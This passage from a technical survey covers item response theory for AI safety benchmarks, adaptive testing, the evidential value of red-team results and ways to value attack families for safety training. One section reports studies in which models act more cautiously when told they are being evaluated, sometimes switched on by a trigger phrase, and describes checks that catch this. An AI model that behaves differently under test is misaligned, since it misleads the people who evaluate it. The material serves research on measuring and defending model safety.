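The formula comes from the probability of the result x, where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The logarithm of that probability is x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P), and its slope with respect to θ is a(x − P). The slope shows how strongly the result pulls the ability estimate up or down. Fisher information is the variance of this slope, which is a²P(1 − P) because x has a variance of P(1 − P).

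The information from different items adds up if their results are independent for a model of a given ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is then roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

The table compares two items, both with a difficulty of 0.

| Item | Chance of passing at ability 0 | Information at ability 0 | Chance of passing at ability 3 | Information at ability 3 |
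|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (a = 2) | 50% | 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.010 |
| Weak (a = 0.5) | 50% | 0.0625 | 82% | 0.037 |

For a model of ability 0, the sharp item carries 16 times as much information as the weak one. For a model of ability 3, the weak item carries nearly four times as much as the sharp one, because the model is almost certain to pass the sharp item. The two items are equally informative at an ability of about 2.2.

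A standard error of 0.5 requires a total information of 4. At ability 0, that takes 4 items like the sharp one or 64 like the weak one. At ability 3, it takes about 405 sharp items or 107 weak ones. A team comparing very safe models should therefore look for harder items. A sharp item with a difficulty of 3 would provide as much information about models at ability 3 as the table's sharp item does at ability 0.

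An item is most informative about a model that has a 50% chance of passing it. Some methods for choosing training prompts also favour success rates near 50%, but for a different reason.

### Adaptive tests

Since the best item depends on the model's ability, which the tester doesn't know in advance, a *computerised adaptive test* estimates the ability as it goes along:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0.
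2. Choose the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Run the item on the model and judge the response.
4. Update the estimate and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

If the model passes the sharp item above, its most probable ability rises from 0 to 0.52, and the next item should have a difficulty near 0.52. Passing the weak item would raise the estimate only to 0.24.

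Stanford AIMS Lab estimates the saving at one half to two thirds of the items a fixed test would need for the same precision. This is only worthwhile if the team uses the items repeatedly, because someone must first run the whole collection on many models to estimate a and b.

### One kind of safety or several

The two-parameter model assumes a single ability underlies the results. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, checked this on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. They collected one response to each item from up to 192 models and scored each response with the benchmark's own judge. They then removed unanswered items and items on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067.

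They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between many scores. This part used the 134 models with a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors as follows:

- **Refusal strictness:** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB all reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, falls at the opposite end of the same factor.
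- **Truthfulness:** This factor combines TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse.
- **Contextual harm:** This factor combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a test built around health questions.

The first factor shows why a team should not simply average safety scores. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so a model that refuses more of everything scores higher on the latter two benchmarks and lower on OR-Bench-Hard. An item that discriminates well on this factor may mostly identify cautious models.

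The third factor is less convincing. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC are scored by searching the response for set phrases instead of using a model as the judge, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Some statistical criteria also indicated two factors and others three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only the existence of at least two as firmly established.

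The choice of what to measure can matter more than the choice of items. With 25 random items, the correlation between the models' estimated and true rankings on the average of all eight benchmarks was 0.65. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, the correlation rose to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of their item-selection methods achieved. The new average is easier to estimate because it measures strictness more consistently, but a developer would not want to maximise it because it gives credit for refusing harmless requests.

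### Short tests compared with random ones

Choosing items by their information is worthwhile only if it works better than drawing the same number at random. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the item parameters on three quarters of the models and tested the selected items on the rest, over 20 random splits. They built a fixed test of 25 items for each of the three factors, and the three tests together use less than 2% of the collection. The table gives the typical error in a model's estimated score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation with the full result.

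| Factor | Error, selected items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, selected items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Selection helped a lot with the ranking for truthfulness but hardly at all for contextual harm.

Adaptive tests had the largest advantage over random selection when they were very short. With about ten items, they estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and the rank correlations were 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items, the reduction in error was between 4% and 21%. With 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For the average across all eight benchmarks, random selection needed about 55 items to match a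 25-item adaptive test, and the two methods became indistinguishable beyond 100 items. The fixed test did better than random selection from 10 to 50 items and worse beyond that.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on six benchmarks, each with 29 to 82 models. They held out ten models at a time and measured how well a subset of items reproduced the ranking from the full benchmark. They built the fixed subset greedily, at each step adding the item that most reduced the total standard error across the models not held out. The table shows the rank correlations at the number of items where the adaptive test first reached 0.90.

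| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive test | Fixed subset | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

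A ranking with a correlation of 0.90 can still contain mistakes. In a ranking of ten models, moving one model by three places gives a correlation of 0.93, and moving it by four gives 0.88.

The adaptive test clearly beat random selection on AIR-Bench, Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTests, and did slightly better on WMDP. On AIR-Bench it used 99.9% fewer items than the full benchmark, but most of that reduction comes from the benchmark's redundancy, because 38 random items already gave a correlation of 0.93. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items. The adaptive test never reached 0.90, and the small number of models (29) may be part of the reason.

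Choosing items by their total information, without recalculating after each choice, worked much less well on some benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, 51 items chosen this way gave a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.87 for the greedy subset and 0.78 for random items. The highest-scoring items probably all measured the same part of the ability range, so an item with high standalone value could have little marginal value once similar items were chosen.

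Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much a benchmark's items vary in how well they tell models apart before deciding whether to select items. Selection should help more if a few items do this much better than the rest. The rule failed on two of their six benchmarks. Selection clearly helped on SimpleSafetyTests, which had the least variation, and gave no benefit on HarmBench, which had more.

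Random selection catches up because AIR-Bench has few items that separate models very well. The selection method soon uses them up, while a larger random sample includes some of them by chance. Both studies also measure success in a way that favors larger subsets. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) points out that any method will predict a benchmark's average perfectly once it has seen every item. The paper therefore sets aside some items and tests predictions only on those, which is harder.

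Ten items can rank models well when the models differ widely, as they did in both studies, but they can't separate two models that are nearly equally safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. That figure is for prompts that weren't selected to tell models apart, so well-chosen items could reduce it.

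### How stable discrimination is

The items that seem to discriminate best are also the most likely to have their discrimination overestimated. Item 3 in the first table divides the six models perfectly. The steeper its curve, the better it fits the data, so a program that looks only for the best fit will keep raising the discrimination parameter *a* without limit. With only six models, an item could easily divide them perfectly by luck.

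Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted the items separately on each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Only 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

The remedy is *regularisation*, which here means building in the assumption that extreme values are unlikely. It raised the figures to 68% and 76%. Even so, a team that picks the sharpest items can expect them to be a quarter to a third less sharp on other models. This is much less of a problem in tests for people, because thousands take them.

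### Detecting models that behave differently under test

Items that are too easy or too hard to help rank models can still reveal that a model is behaving unusually. If a model fails easy items but passes hard ones, that pattern is improbable at any ability level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a check based on this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should therefore be as cautious as possible. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the check flagged 90% of the runs in which a model was cautious only in its weakest category, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on.

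When models were cautious on every item, the check caught only 35% of runs, because the results looked like those of a model that was simply stricter. Comparing each model's ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs. The models were following a written instruction, and a model trained to hide the difference might be harder to catch.

An adaptive test is badly suited to the first check because it mostly uses items that the model has an even chance of passing, and neither result on such an item is surprising.

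### What a short test can miss

**A short test can reproduce the results of a benchmark that does not predict behaviour in use.** Both studies measure agreement with the full benchmark, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that such agreement does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Kaur compared the wording of prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

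The case for short tests is that they have the benchmark's faults but add few of their own, and that they save money for other tests. For example, a developer could check a model every week during training and spend the savings on testing kinds of attack the benchmark leaves out.

**Items chosen on past models may not suit new ones.** Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are tested. If developers train their next models to resist an attack, all of the new models may pass an item that used to divide models evenly. Both studies tested their items on randomly chosen models from the same collection, which is an easier test than using models released later.

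*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) ran the stricter test on a different task, predicting a new model's scores on whole benchmarks from a few of its other scores. The only other data came from models released earlier. A few results from the new model improved the predictions more than data on additional older models did. A team with a short safety test could likewise run some random items from the full collection on each new model and re-estimate the parameters if they don't fit the results.

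Once all models pass an item, its pass rate no longer distinguishes between them, and re-estimating it doesn't help. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) instead tries to predict a model's ability on harder items from the reasoning and tool use in its correct answers to easy ones.

**A rare catastrophic failure can have little effect on a ranking.** If 191 of 192 models refuse to help build a biological weapon and one complies, the item gives almost no information about how to rank the other 191. If the model that complied is otherwise fairly safe, the item will also have low discrimination, and a selection method would drop it. Yet for anyone considering releasing that model, it may be the most important result in the test. Both studies also removed items that no model failed, although a future model might fail them.

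Discrimination measures how useful an item is for ranking models, not how severe a failure on it would be. A team can therefore keep a separate list of items that every model must pass, run all of them in every evaluation, and report each failure individually instead of averaging it into a score.

### Items selected against one model

Red-teamers usually look for prompts that break a particular model, and a benchmark made from those prompts is unfair to that model. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 20 of those prompts break both. If a team builds its benchmark from the 100 prompts that broke the first model, the first model will fail all 100 and the second will fail 20.

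A test set made of every prompt that broke either model has 180 items, and each model fails 56% of them. This set is fair for comparing these two models but not for comparing them with a new one. A third, equally safe model that shares 20 failures with each of the others would fail at most 22% of the items and look much safer than both.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering test questions against one model affected the results of 18 language models of that time. They used four sets of questions about language and common sense. For each model in turn, they removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer using that model's internal representation of the text, then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

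Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one set, where random guessing scores 33%, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. But the ranking depended on which model was used for filtering. A model usually fell several places on questions filtered with its own base model, and never rose.

The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators disagreed. The narrower range of scores made the rankings more sensitive to a few such questions. The red-teaming equivalent would be a benchmark full of borderline requests, where the ranking depends on what the judge considers harmful.

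Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models and advise against using those same models to measure how hard the filtered set is. Dziemian and colleagues capped the number of attacks from each pairing of a model and a target behaviour, which also limited how much any one model could shape their benchmark. The safest way to compare models is to find the items using models outside the comparison.

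The opposite bias can also occur. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that if models from one family write the items, the items may not test that family's own blind spots, which makes the family look safer than it is.

### What a clean result is worth

Discrimination matters even if a team is testing only one model, because it determines how much the team learns when an attack fails. Kaur works this out for any testing procedure, from a single prompt to a long campaign by an expert. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure produces a harmful response if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if the model is acceptably safe. After n independent runs without a harmful response, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

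((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

The evidence in bits is the base-2 logarithm of this number, ignoring the sign, so one bit halves the odds. The table applies the formula to a model that the team initially thinks has a 50% chance of being unsafe.

| Procedure, with no harmful response | q₁ | q₀ | Evidence in bits | Chance that the model is unsafe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign that rarely works on safe models | 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 10% |
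| One campaign that works on most models | 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 40% |
| One campaign that works equally on all models | 90% | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| 520 separate prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 | 44% |

In the first row, a failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 1/9, so even odds become 1 to 9, a 10% chance. A success multiplies the odds by q₁/q₀, which is 9 for the first campaign, 1.06 for the second and 1 for the third. All three campaigns succeed equally often on unsafe models, but the third is uninformative whether it succeeds or fails, because it succeeds just as often on safe ones.

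Kaur chose all of these rates to illustrate the formula and measured none of them. Kaur is affiliated with APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and the argument favours the skilled testing that security companies sell. The arithmetic is easy to check, but one caption in the paper gives the difference in evidence between two of the campaigns as a factor of about 100, while the figures give a factor of 5.4 per campaign.

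The formula also shows when a clean benchmark result is informative. If a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 3.8 bits and cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the two possible rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the same result provides only 0.04 bits. Cutting the odds by a factor of ten would take about 460 prompts in the first case and 46,000 in the second. For very rare harms, a more discriminating procedure is therefore more useful than a longer list of similar prompts.

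A single failure can provide stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result, depending on which failure rates are compared. At the lower pair of rates, one failure in 520 prompts provides 0.96 bits of evidence for the higher rate, far more than a clean result provides against it. At the higher pair, one failure is evidence for the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time would have failed about five times.

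These calculations assume independent runs. If an expert tries 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, counting them as 100 runs instead of one campaign would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Near-duplicate prompts cause a milder form of this problem. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would provide about as much evidence as 274 independent prompts.

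The hardest part is finding q₁ and q₀. A team can estimate q₁ by running the procedure on a model it knows to be unsafe, but this estimate will be too high if the target detects tests and behaves better during them. To estimate q₀, the team needs a model it already has good reason to consider safe. If the team can only put an upper limit on q₀, using that limit in the formula gives a cautious estimate of what a clean result is worth.

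## Measuring what a model gains from training on a prompt

A prompt that often breaks a model, or that separates safe models from unsafe ones, may still be poor training material. The direct way to measure its training value is to train the model with and without it and compare the results. A single prompt among thousands rarely changes a model enough to measure, so most researchers add or remove whole attack families or datasets instead.

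### Defining the gain

The *training value* of a prompt, or of a family of prompts, is the change in a stated utility when a developer adds it to the training set. A simple utility rewards robustness to held-out attacks, which the developer keeps out of training, and subtracts a penalty for over-refusal:

v(S) = [R(S) − R(∅)] − λ × [O(S) − O(∅)]

Here R(S) is the share of held-out attacks that the model resists after training on the set S, O(S) is the share of harmless requests that it refuses after that training, and ∅ means no extra training. The weight λ is the number of points of robustness the developer would give up to avoid one point of over-refusal.

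Which family looks better can depend on the weight λ. Suppose training on family A raises robustness by 35 percentage points and over-refusal by 5, while training on family B raises them by 30 and 2. With λ = 1, A is worth more (0.30 versus 0.28), but with λ = 2, B is worth more (0.26 versus 0.25).

Training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks, so *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) measures general ability alongside robustness and over-refusal. It also removes training prompts that duplicate its HarmBench test prompts, because a model could otherwise do well on the test by memorising it.

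### Three ways to assign credit

Suppose a developer trains the same starting model on every combination of three attack families, and measures these utilities:

| Training set | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The *add-one* value of a family is what it achieves alone, v({i}) − v(∅). The *leave-one-out* value is what the developer loses by removing it from the full set N, v(N) − v(N without i). The Shapley value, the average marginal value over all orders, is

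φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], over all sets S that do not contain i

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the families in S come before i. Three families can be ordered in six ways. A adds 0.30 in the three orders where it comes before B and 0.06 in the three where it comes after B, so its average contribution is (3 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.06)/6 = 0.18.

| Family | Add-one | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
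|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The differences all come from the overlap of 0.24 between A's and B's gains (0.30 + 0.28 − 0.34). As with the near-duplicate prompts described earlier, add-one counts the overlap for both families, leave-one-out counts it for neither, and the Shapley value splits it evenly. C doesn't overlap with the other families, so its value is 0.10 under every method.

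Leave-one-out therefore ranks C first, although C is the weakest family alone. This ranking is right if the developer has trained on all three and must drop one. But the values don't show what happens if the developer drops two. The losses from removing A and B separately add up to 0.10, while removing them together would give a loss of 0.34.

If there is room for only two families, the developer should use A and C, which together have a utility of 0.40. A and B have the highest Shapley values but are the worst pair, with a utility of 0.34, because they overlap.

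Leave-one-out happens to pick the best pair here, but with room for only one family it would pick C, the worst. Greedy selection finds the best set in both cases. It picks A first and then C, because C adds 0.10 to A and B would add only 0.04.

### The cost in training runs

Every utility in the first table except v(∅) requires a separately trained model. The next table lists the number of training runs needed for n families and a final set of k, assuming one run per set is enough.

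| Method | Runs | 3 families, choose 2 | 10 families, choose 4 | 20 families, choose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | n | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Greedy selection | nk − k(k − 1)/2 | 5 | 34 | 90 |
| Trying every set of size k | n!/(k!(n − k)!) | 3 | 210 | 15,504 |

A developer can estimate Shapley values from a sample of the possible orders. Twenty random orders of ten families take at most 181 runs, because every order ends with the same full set.

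One run per set is often too few, because training twice on the same data with different random seeds gives slightly different models. Suppose the utility varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. A leave-one-out value is the difference between two runs, so its standard deviation is about 0.042, and B's true value could easily be zero even though its measured value is 0.04. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 18 runs with B and 18 without. The effect of one prompt out of a thousand would usually be far smaller, and measuring it would take an impractical number of runs.

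Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reduce the cost of Shapley values to one run per source. Their method applies to preference data, in which each example consists of a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Training on such data changes how probable the model finds each response. If the training reaches its exact optimum and uses one source at a time, the changes in log-probability add up, apart from a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. The score that a model trained on the sources in S would give to response y is then

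log π₀(y) + Σ [log πᵢ(y) − log π₀(y)], over all sources i in S

where π₀ is the original model and πᵢ is the model trained on source i alone.

The utility of two sources together need not equal the sum of their separate utilities, so the method can still detect redundancy. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer a log-probability 1.0 higher than a refusal. Source A reduces this gap by 1.5 and source B by 1.2. Either source alone makes the refusal more probable than the harmful answer, so adding the other does not change which response is more probable.

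Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues tested the formula on four small models and nine sources of general preference data. They trained the models on some combinations of three, six and nine sources and compared the results with the formula's reconstruction. The errors were at most twice the difference between repeated runs on the same data. Using the formula, they could calculate the Shapley values from nine training runs per model instead of 511.

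Red teams would find the method harder to use. It scores fixed responses and cannot generate new ones. A developer could therefore compare a prepared refusal with a prepared harmful answer, but could not measure the model's ordinary attack success rate. The method also reconstructs models trained on one source after another, while developers often mix their sources.

### AttackSHAP and choosing a set of attacks

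Zhou and colleagues apply these ideas to attack categories such as role-play and requests in a rare language. They call an attack's Shapley value its AttackSHAP score. The utility can be any result the developer measures after building a defence from a set of attacks, so the method doesn't require access to the model's weights.

To save runs, a developer can measure the utility of some sets and train a *surrogate model* to predict the rest. Its input is a row of ones and zeros showing which attacks are in the set. The surrogate can then estimate the Shapley values and the best set of any size with almost no extra compute. The alternative is greedy selection with real measurements, which takes less compute when the developer needs a set of only one size.

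They tested both methods on 90 *synthetic landscapes*, formulas that assign a utility to every possible subset of 20 imaginary attacks. All 1,048,576 utilities are known, so the researchers could compare each choice with the true best set, though the test involves no model or prompt. They built diminishing returns into the formulas and made some pairs of attacks redundant and others complementary.

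The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved. A random set scores 0% on average and the best possible set scores 100%.

| How the set was chosen | 1 attack | 3 attacks | 5 attacks | 7 attacks | 9 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest add-one values | 100% | 53% | 47% | 38% | 32% |
| Highest leave-one-out values | 34% | 36% | 45% | 57% | 64% |
| Highest exact Shapley values | 65% | 61% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
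| Greedy selection | 100% | 85% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Search with the surrogate | 60% | 73% | 74% | 80% | 85% |

Add-one works best for small sets because it measures an attack's value with no other attacks present, while leave-one-out works best for larger sets because it measures that value with all the others present. Shapley values average over both cases and do moderately well at all set sizes. But even exact Shapley values missed about a third of the possible improvement, because ranking attacks individually ignores which ones overlap.

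The differences look smaller in the original units. For sets of five, the average utility was 0.548 for random sets, 0.681 for sets chosen by highest Shapley value, 0.714 for greedy selection and 0.745 for the best sets. The researchers chose how much redundancy to build into the landscapes, which therefore show how ranking by credit can fail, but not how often it does so with real attacks.

The surrogate's Shapley estimates were at least as accurate as those of existing methods. It needed hundreds of measured utilities, while the other methods needed thousands or tens of thousands.

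### Tests on language models

Zhou and colleagues then used three language models and ten attack categories. Each model served a different purpose, so no single experiment tests the whole method.

An experiment with Llama 3 8B tested whether the attacks that break a model most often are also the most useful for defending it. The experiment used *in-context defence*, which adds examples of an attack and a suitable refusal to the model's prompt. For each category, it compared the attack success rate (ASR) on the undefended model with the utility of a defence built from that category alone.

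| Attack category | ASR without defence | ASR rank | Utility of the defence | Utility rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

An optimised suffix is a string of characters that a program has tuned to break the model, and refusal suppression is an instruction not to refuse or apologise. Role-play prompts never worked on the undefended model, but training on them produced the second-best defence. Across all ten categories, the rank correlation between attack success rate and utility was 0.215.

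With only ten categories, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.75, so the result is compatible with a fairly strong positive correlation, none, or a negative one. First and seventh place differ in utility by only 0.058, and small measurement errors could reorder the ranking. Because the experiment changed the prompt and left the model's weights alone, it does not show which attacks make good training data. A model might copy the refusals in its prompt for reasons that have little to do with what it would learn from training on the same examples.

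In the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, which did involve training, the researchers measured the utility of 300 sets of attacks, fitted the surrogate to some and tested its predictions on the others. The rank correlation between predicted and measured utility was 0.89 with 50 sets for fitting and 0.92 with 150. Fitting on 200 brought no further improvement. The surrogate can evidently interpolate between real training runs, though some of its accuracy could simply reflect the number of attacks in each set. The experiment did not compare ASR with training value or check whether the sets the surrogate would choose are the best ones.

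The third experiment chose sets of two and four attacks for an in-context defence of Ministral 3 8B. Its utility was

0.8 × (relative reduction in ASR) + 0.2 × (1 − over-refusal rate)

with over-refusal measured on XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The undefended model scored 0.20.

| How the set was chosen | 2 attacks | 4 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five sets | 0.62 | 0.53 |
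| Highest ASR | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Highest add-one values | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Highest leave-one-out values | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Greedy selection, or search with the surrogate | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Greedy selection and the surrogate chose the same sets and did clearly better than the alternatives. One of the two attacks in the best pair was not among the four with the highest add-one values, so it must have complemented the other. Attacks can also interfere with each other, which may be why random sets of four did worse than random sets of two, but five sets are too few to be sure.

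Some of the advantage comes from how the researchers measured it. Greedy selection picks whichever set scores highest on the same utility that the table reports, so it benefits from lucky measurements. A fairer comparison would score the chosen sets on new attacks. The utility also penalizes over-refusal only lightly. A model that refused every request would score 0.80, more than any set in the table except the two best and the four attacks with the highest ASR.

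That last set makes the case against ASR less clear. It shares three of its four attacks with the best set and scores far above the random average, while the two attacks with the highest ASR did slightly worse than random. The comparison also doesn't include sets chosen by Shapley value, so the evidence that high Shapley values are a poor guide to the best set comes from the synthetic landscapes.

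Zhou and colleagues note that their method makes sense only if the defence depends on which attacks the developer selects. If the defence were a fixed reminder to behave safely, for example, every set of attacks would have the same utility.

### Whether adversarial data beats ordinary data

All these methods assign credit among attacks, but they don't show whether a developer should pay for adversarial examples at all when ordinary ones are cheaper. Two experiments from 2021 tested this directly. Neither concerned safety, and the models are now very old, but both controlled how people wrote the examples, which few later experiments have done.

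In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned paid workers to three groups. All the workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing a model. Workers who faced a model received a $0.15 bonus for each question it got wrong. In all, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions.

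The researchers then built training sets of equal size from the same passages. The sets for BERT had about 11,300 questions each. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, another a random sample of questions from workers trying to fool it, and the third ordinary questions. They trained each of three models ten times on each set. The table shows the share of answers that were exactly right, first on questions an earlier study had collected to fool a model called RoBERTa, and then on average over 12 other question sets.

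| Model and test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample of attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, adversarial test | 11% | 12% | 9% |
| RoBERTa, adversarial test | 22% | 21% | 13% |
| ELECTRA, adversarial test | 14% | 15% | 12% |
| BERT, 12 other sets | 23% | 30% | 33% |
| RoBERTa, 12 other sets | 38% | 43% | 44% |
| ELECTRA, 12 other sets | 30% | 34% | 36% |

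Training on adversarial questions improved performance on the adversarial test but hurt it elsewhere. For BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of the 12 other test sets, by more than 10 percentage points on six of them. The gap narrowed on many of the sets when the researchers added the new questions to the 23,100 they already had.

The comparison between the first two columns matters most for anyone who filters training prompts by attack success. Keeping only the successful questions made all three models perform worse on the 12 other sets. This may be partly because the filter removes some types of question more than others. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions started with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample of attempts to fool BERT and only 50 in the successful attempts. BERT was probably good at dates, so the workers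 had little reason to ask about them, and the filter removed most of the date questions they did ask.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when collection continues for many rounds. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements that did or did not follow from it. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the statements the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds. After other workers checked the labels, about 7,000 to 7,700 statements per group remained.

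The test consisted of 979 statements about the same paragraphs, written by researchers without a model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. Their benefit then levelled off, while the adversarial statements continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements from the third group was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time.

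Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because it took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues consider them worth the price, since buying more ordinary statements brought little improvement by the later rounds. A newer model trained on the same data had an accuracy of 83.1% with ordinary statements and 85.8% with those from the third group, so part of the gain carried over.

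The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, and ordinary data also gave better results in the early rounds of the longer study. The longer study measured its gain from adversarial data on the same ten paragraphs it used in training. On two outside test sets, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy, so adversarial data did not help there either, though it did no harm.

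Two other differences probably contributed. Wallace and colleagues had around 700 training statements per paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage. People who write hundreds of ordinary statements about one paragraph start to repeat themselves, but having to beat an improving model forces them to find something new. By several measures, the third group's statements were more varied and more complex. Wallace and colleagues also kept statements that failed to fool the model, so their data is more like the earlier study's random sample of attempts than its set of successful questions.

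### Controlled comparisons in safety training

Many papers show that a model becomes safer after training on red-team prompts. This result is weak evidence of the prompts' value if the test attacks come from the same source as the training prompts, as they did in the fine-tuning on Rainbow Teaming prompts.

In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested on other sources as well. They trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of their own red-team prompts, paired with refusals, and 7,000 general instructions.

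| Test | ASR before training | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed prompts, harder set | 70.4% | 0.4% |
| ReNeLLM attacks | 44.6% | 19.4% |
| BeaverTails requests | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| CodeChameleon attacks | 2.6% | 3.7% |

Measured by the reduction in attack success rate, the same 2,000 prompts have a training value of 0.70, 0.25, 0.01 or −0.01, depending on the test. The last two values are small partly because the model already resisted almost all the prompts in those tests. Its score on a conversation benchmark of general ability fell from 7.2 to 7.0 out of 10. Since the researchers did not train a comparison model on ordinary harmful requests, we cannot tell from the results whether the attacks themselves mattered or whether any 2,000 refusals would have worked as well.

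Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled test of the attacks in *CHASE*. They trained one model to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama 3.1 8B would answer them, without showing it any known attack. They then trained Llama to refuse about 800 successful rewrites and about 800 of the original requests. In a final stage, they mixed in helpful answers to harmless prompts to limit over-refusal.

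They tested the result on 200 harmful requests, using five attack methods that were not used in training. The average StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how much specific and convincing help a response gives, fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. The researchers then repeated the procedure with one change, replacing the rewrites with prompts from the attack method PAIR. This version became much more resistant to PAIR, but the average reduction was only 28.6%. Compared with the first version, it did worst on the methods that differ most from PAIR.

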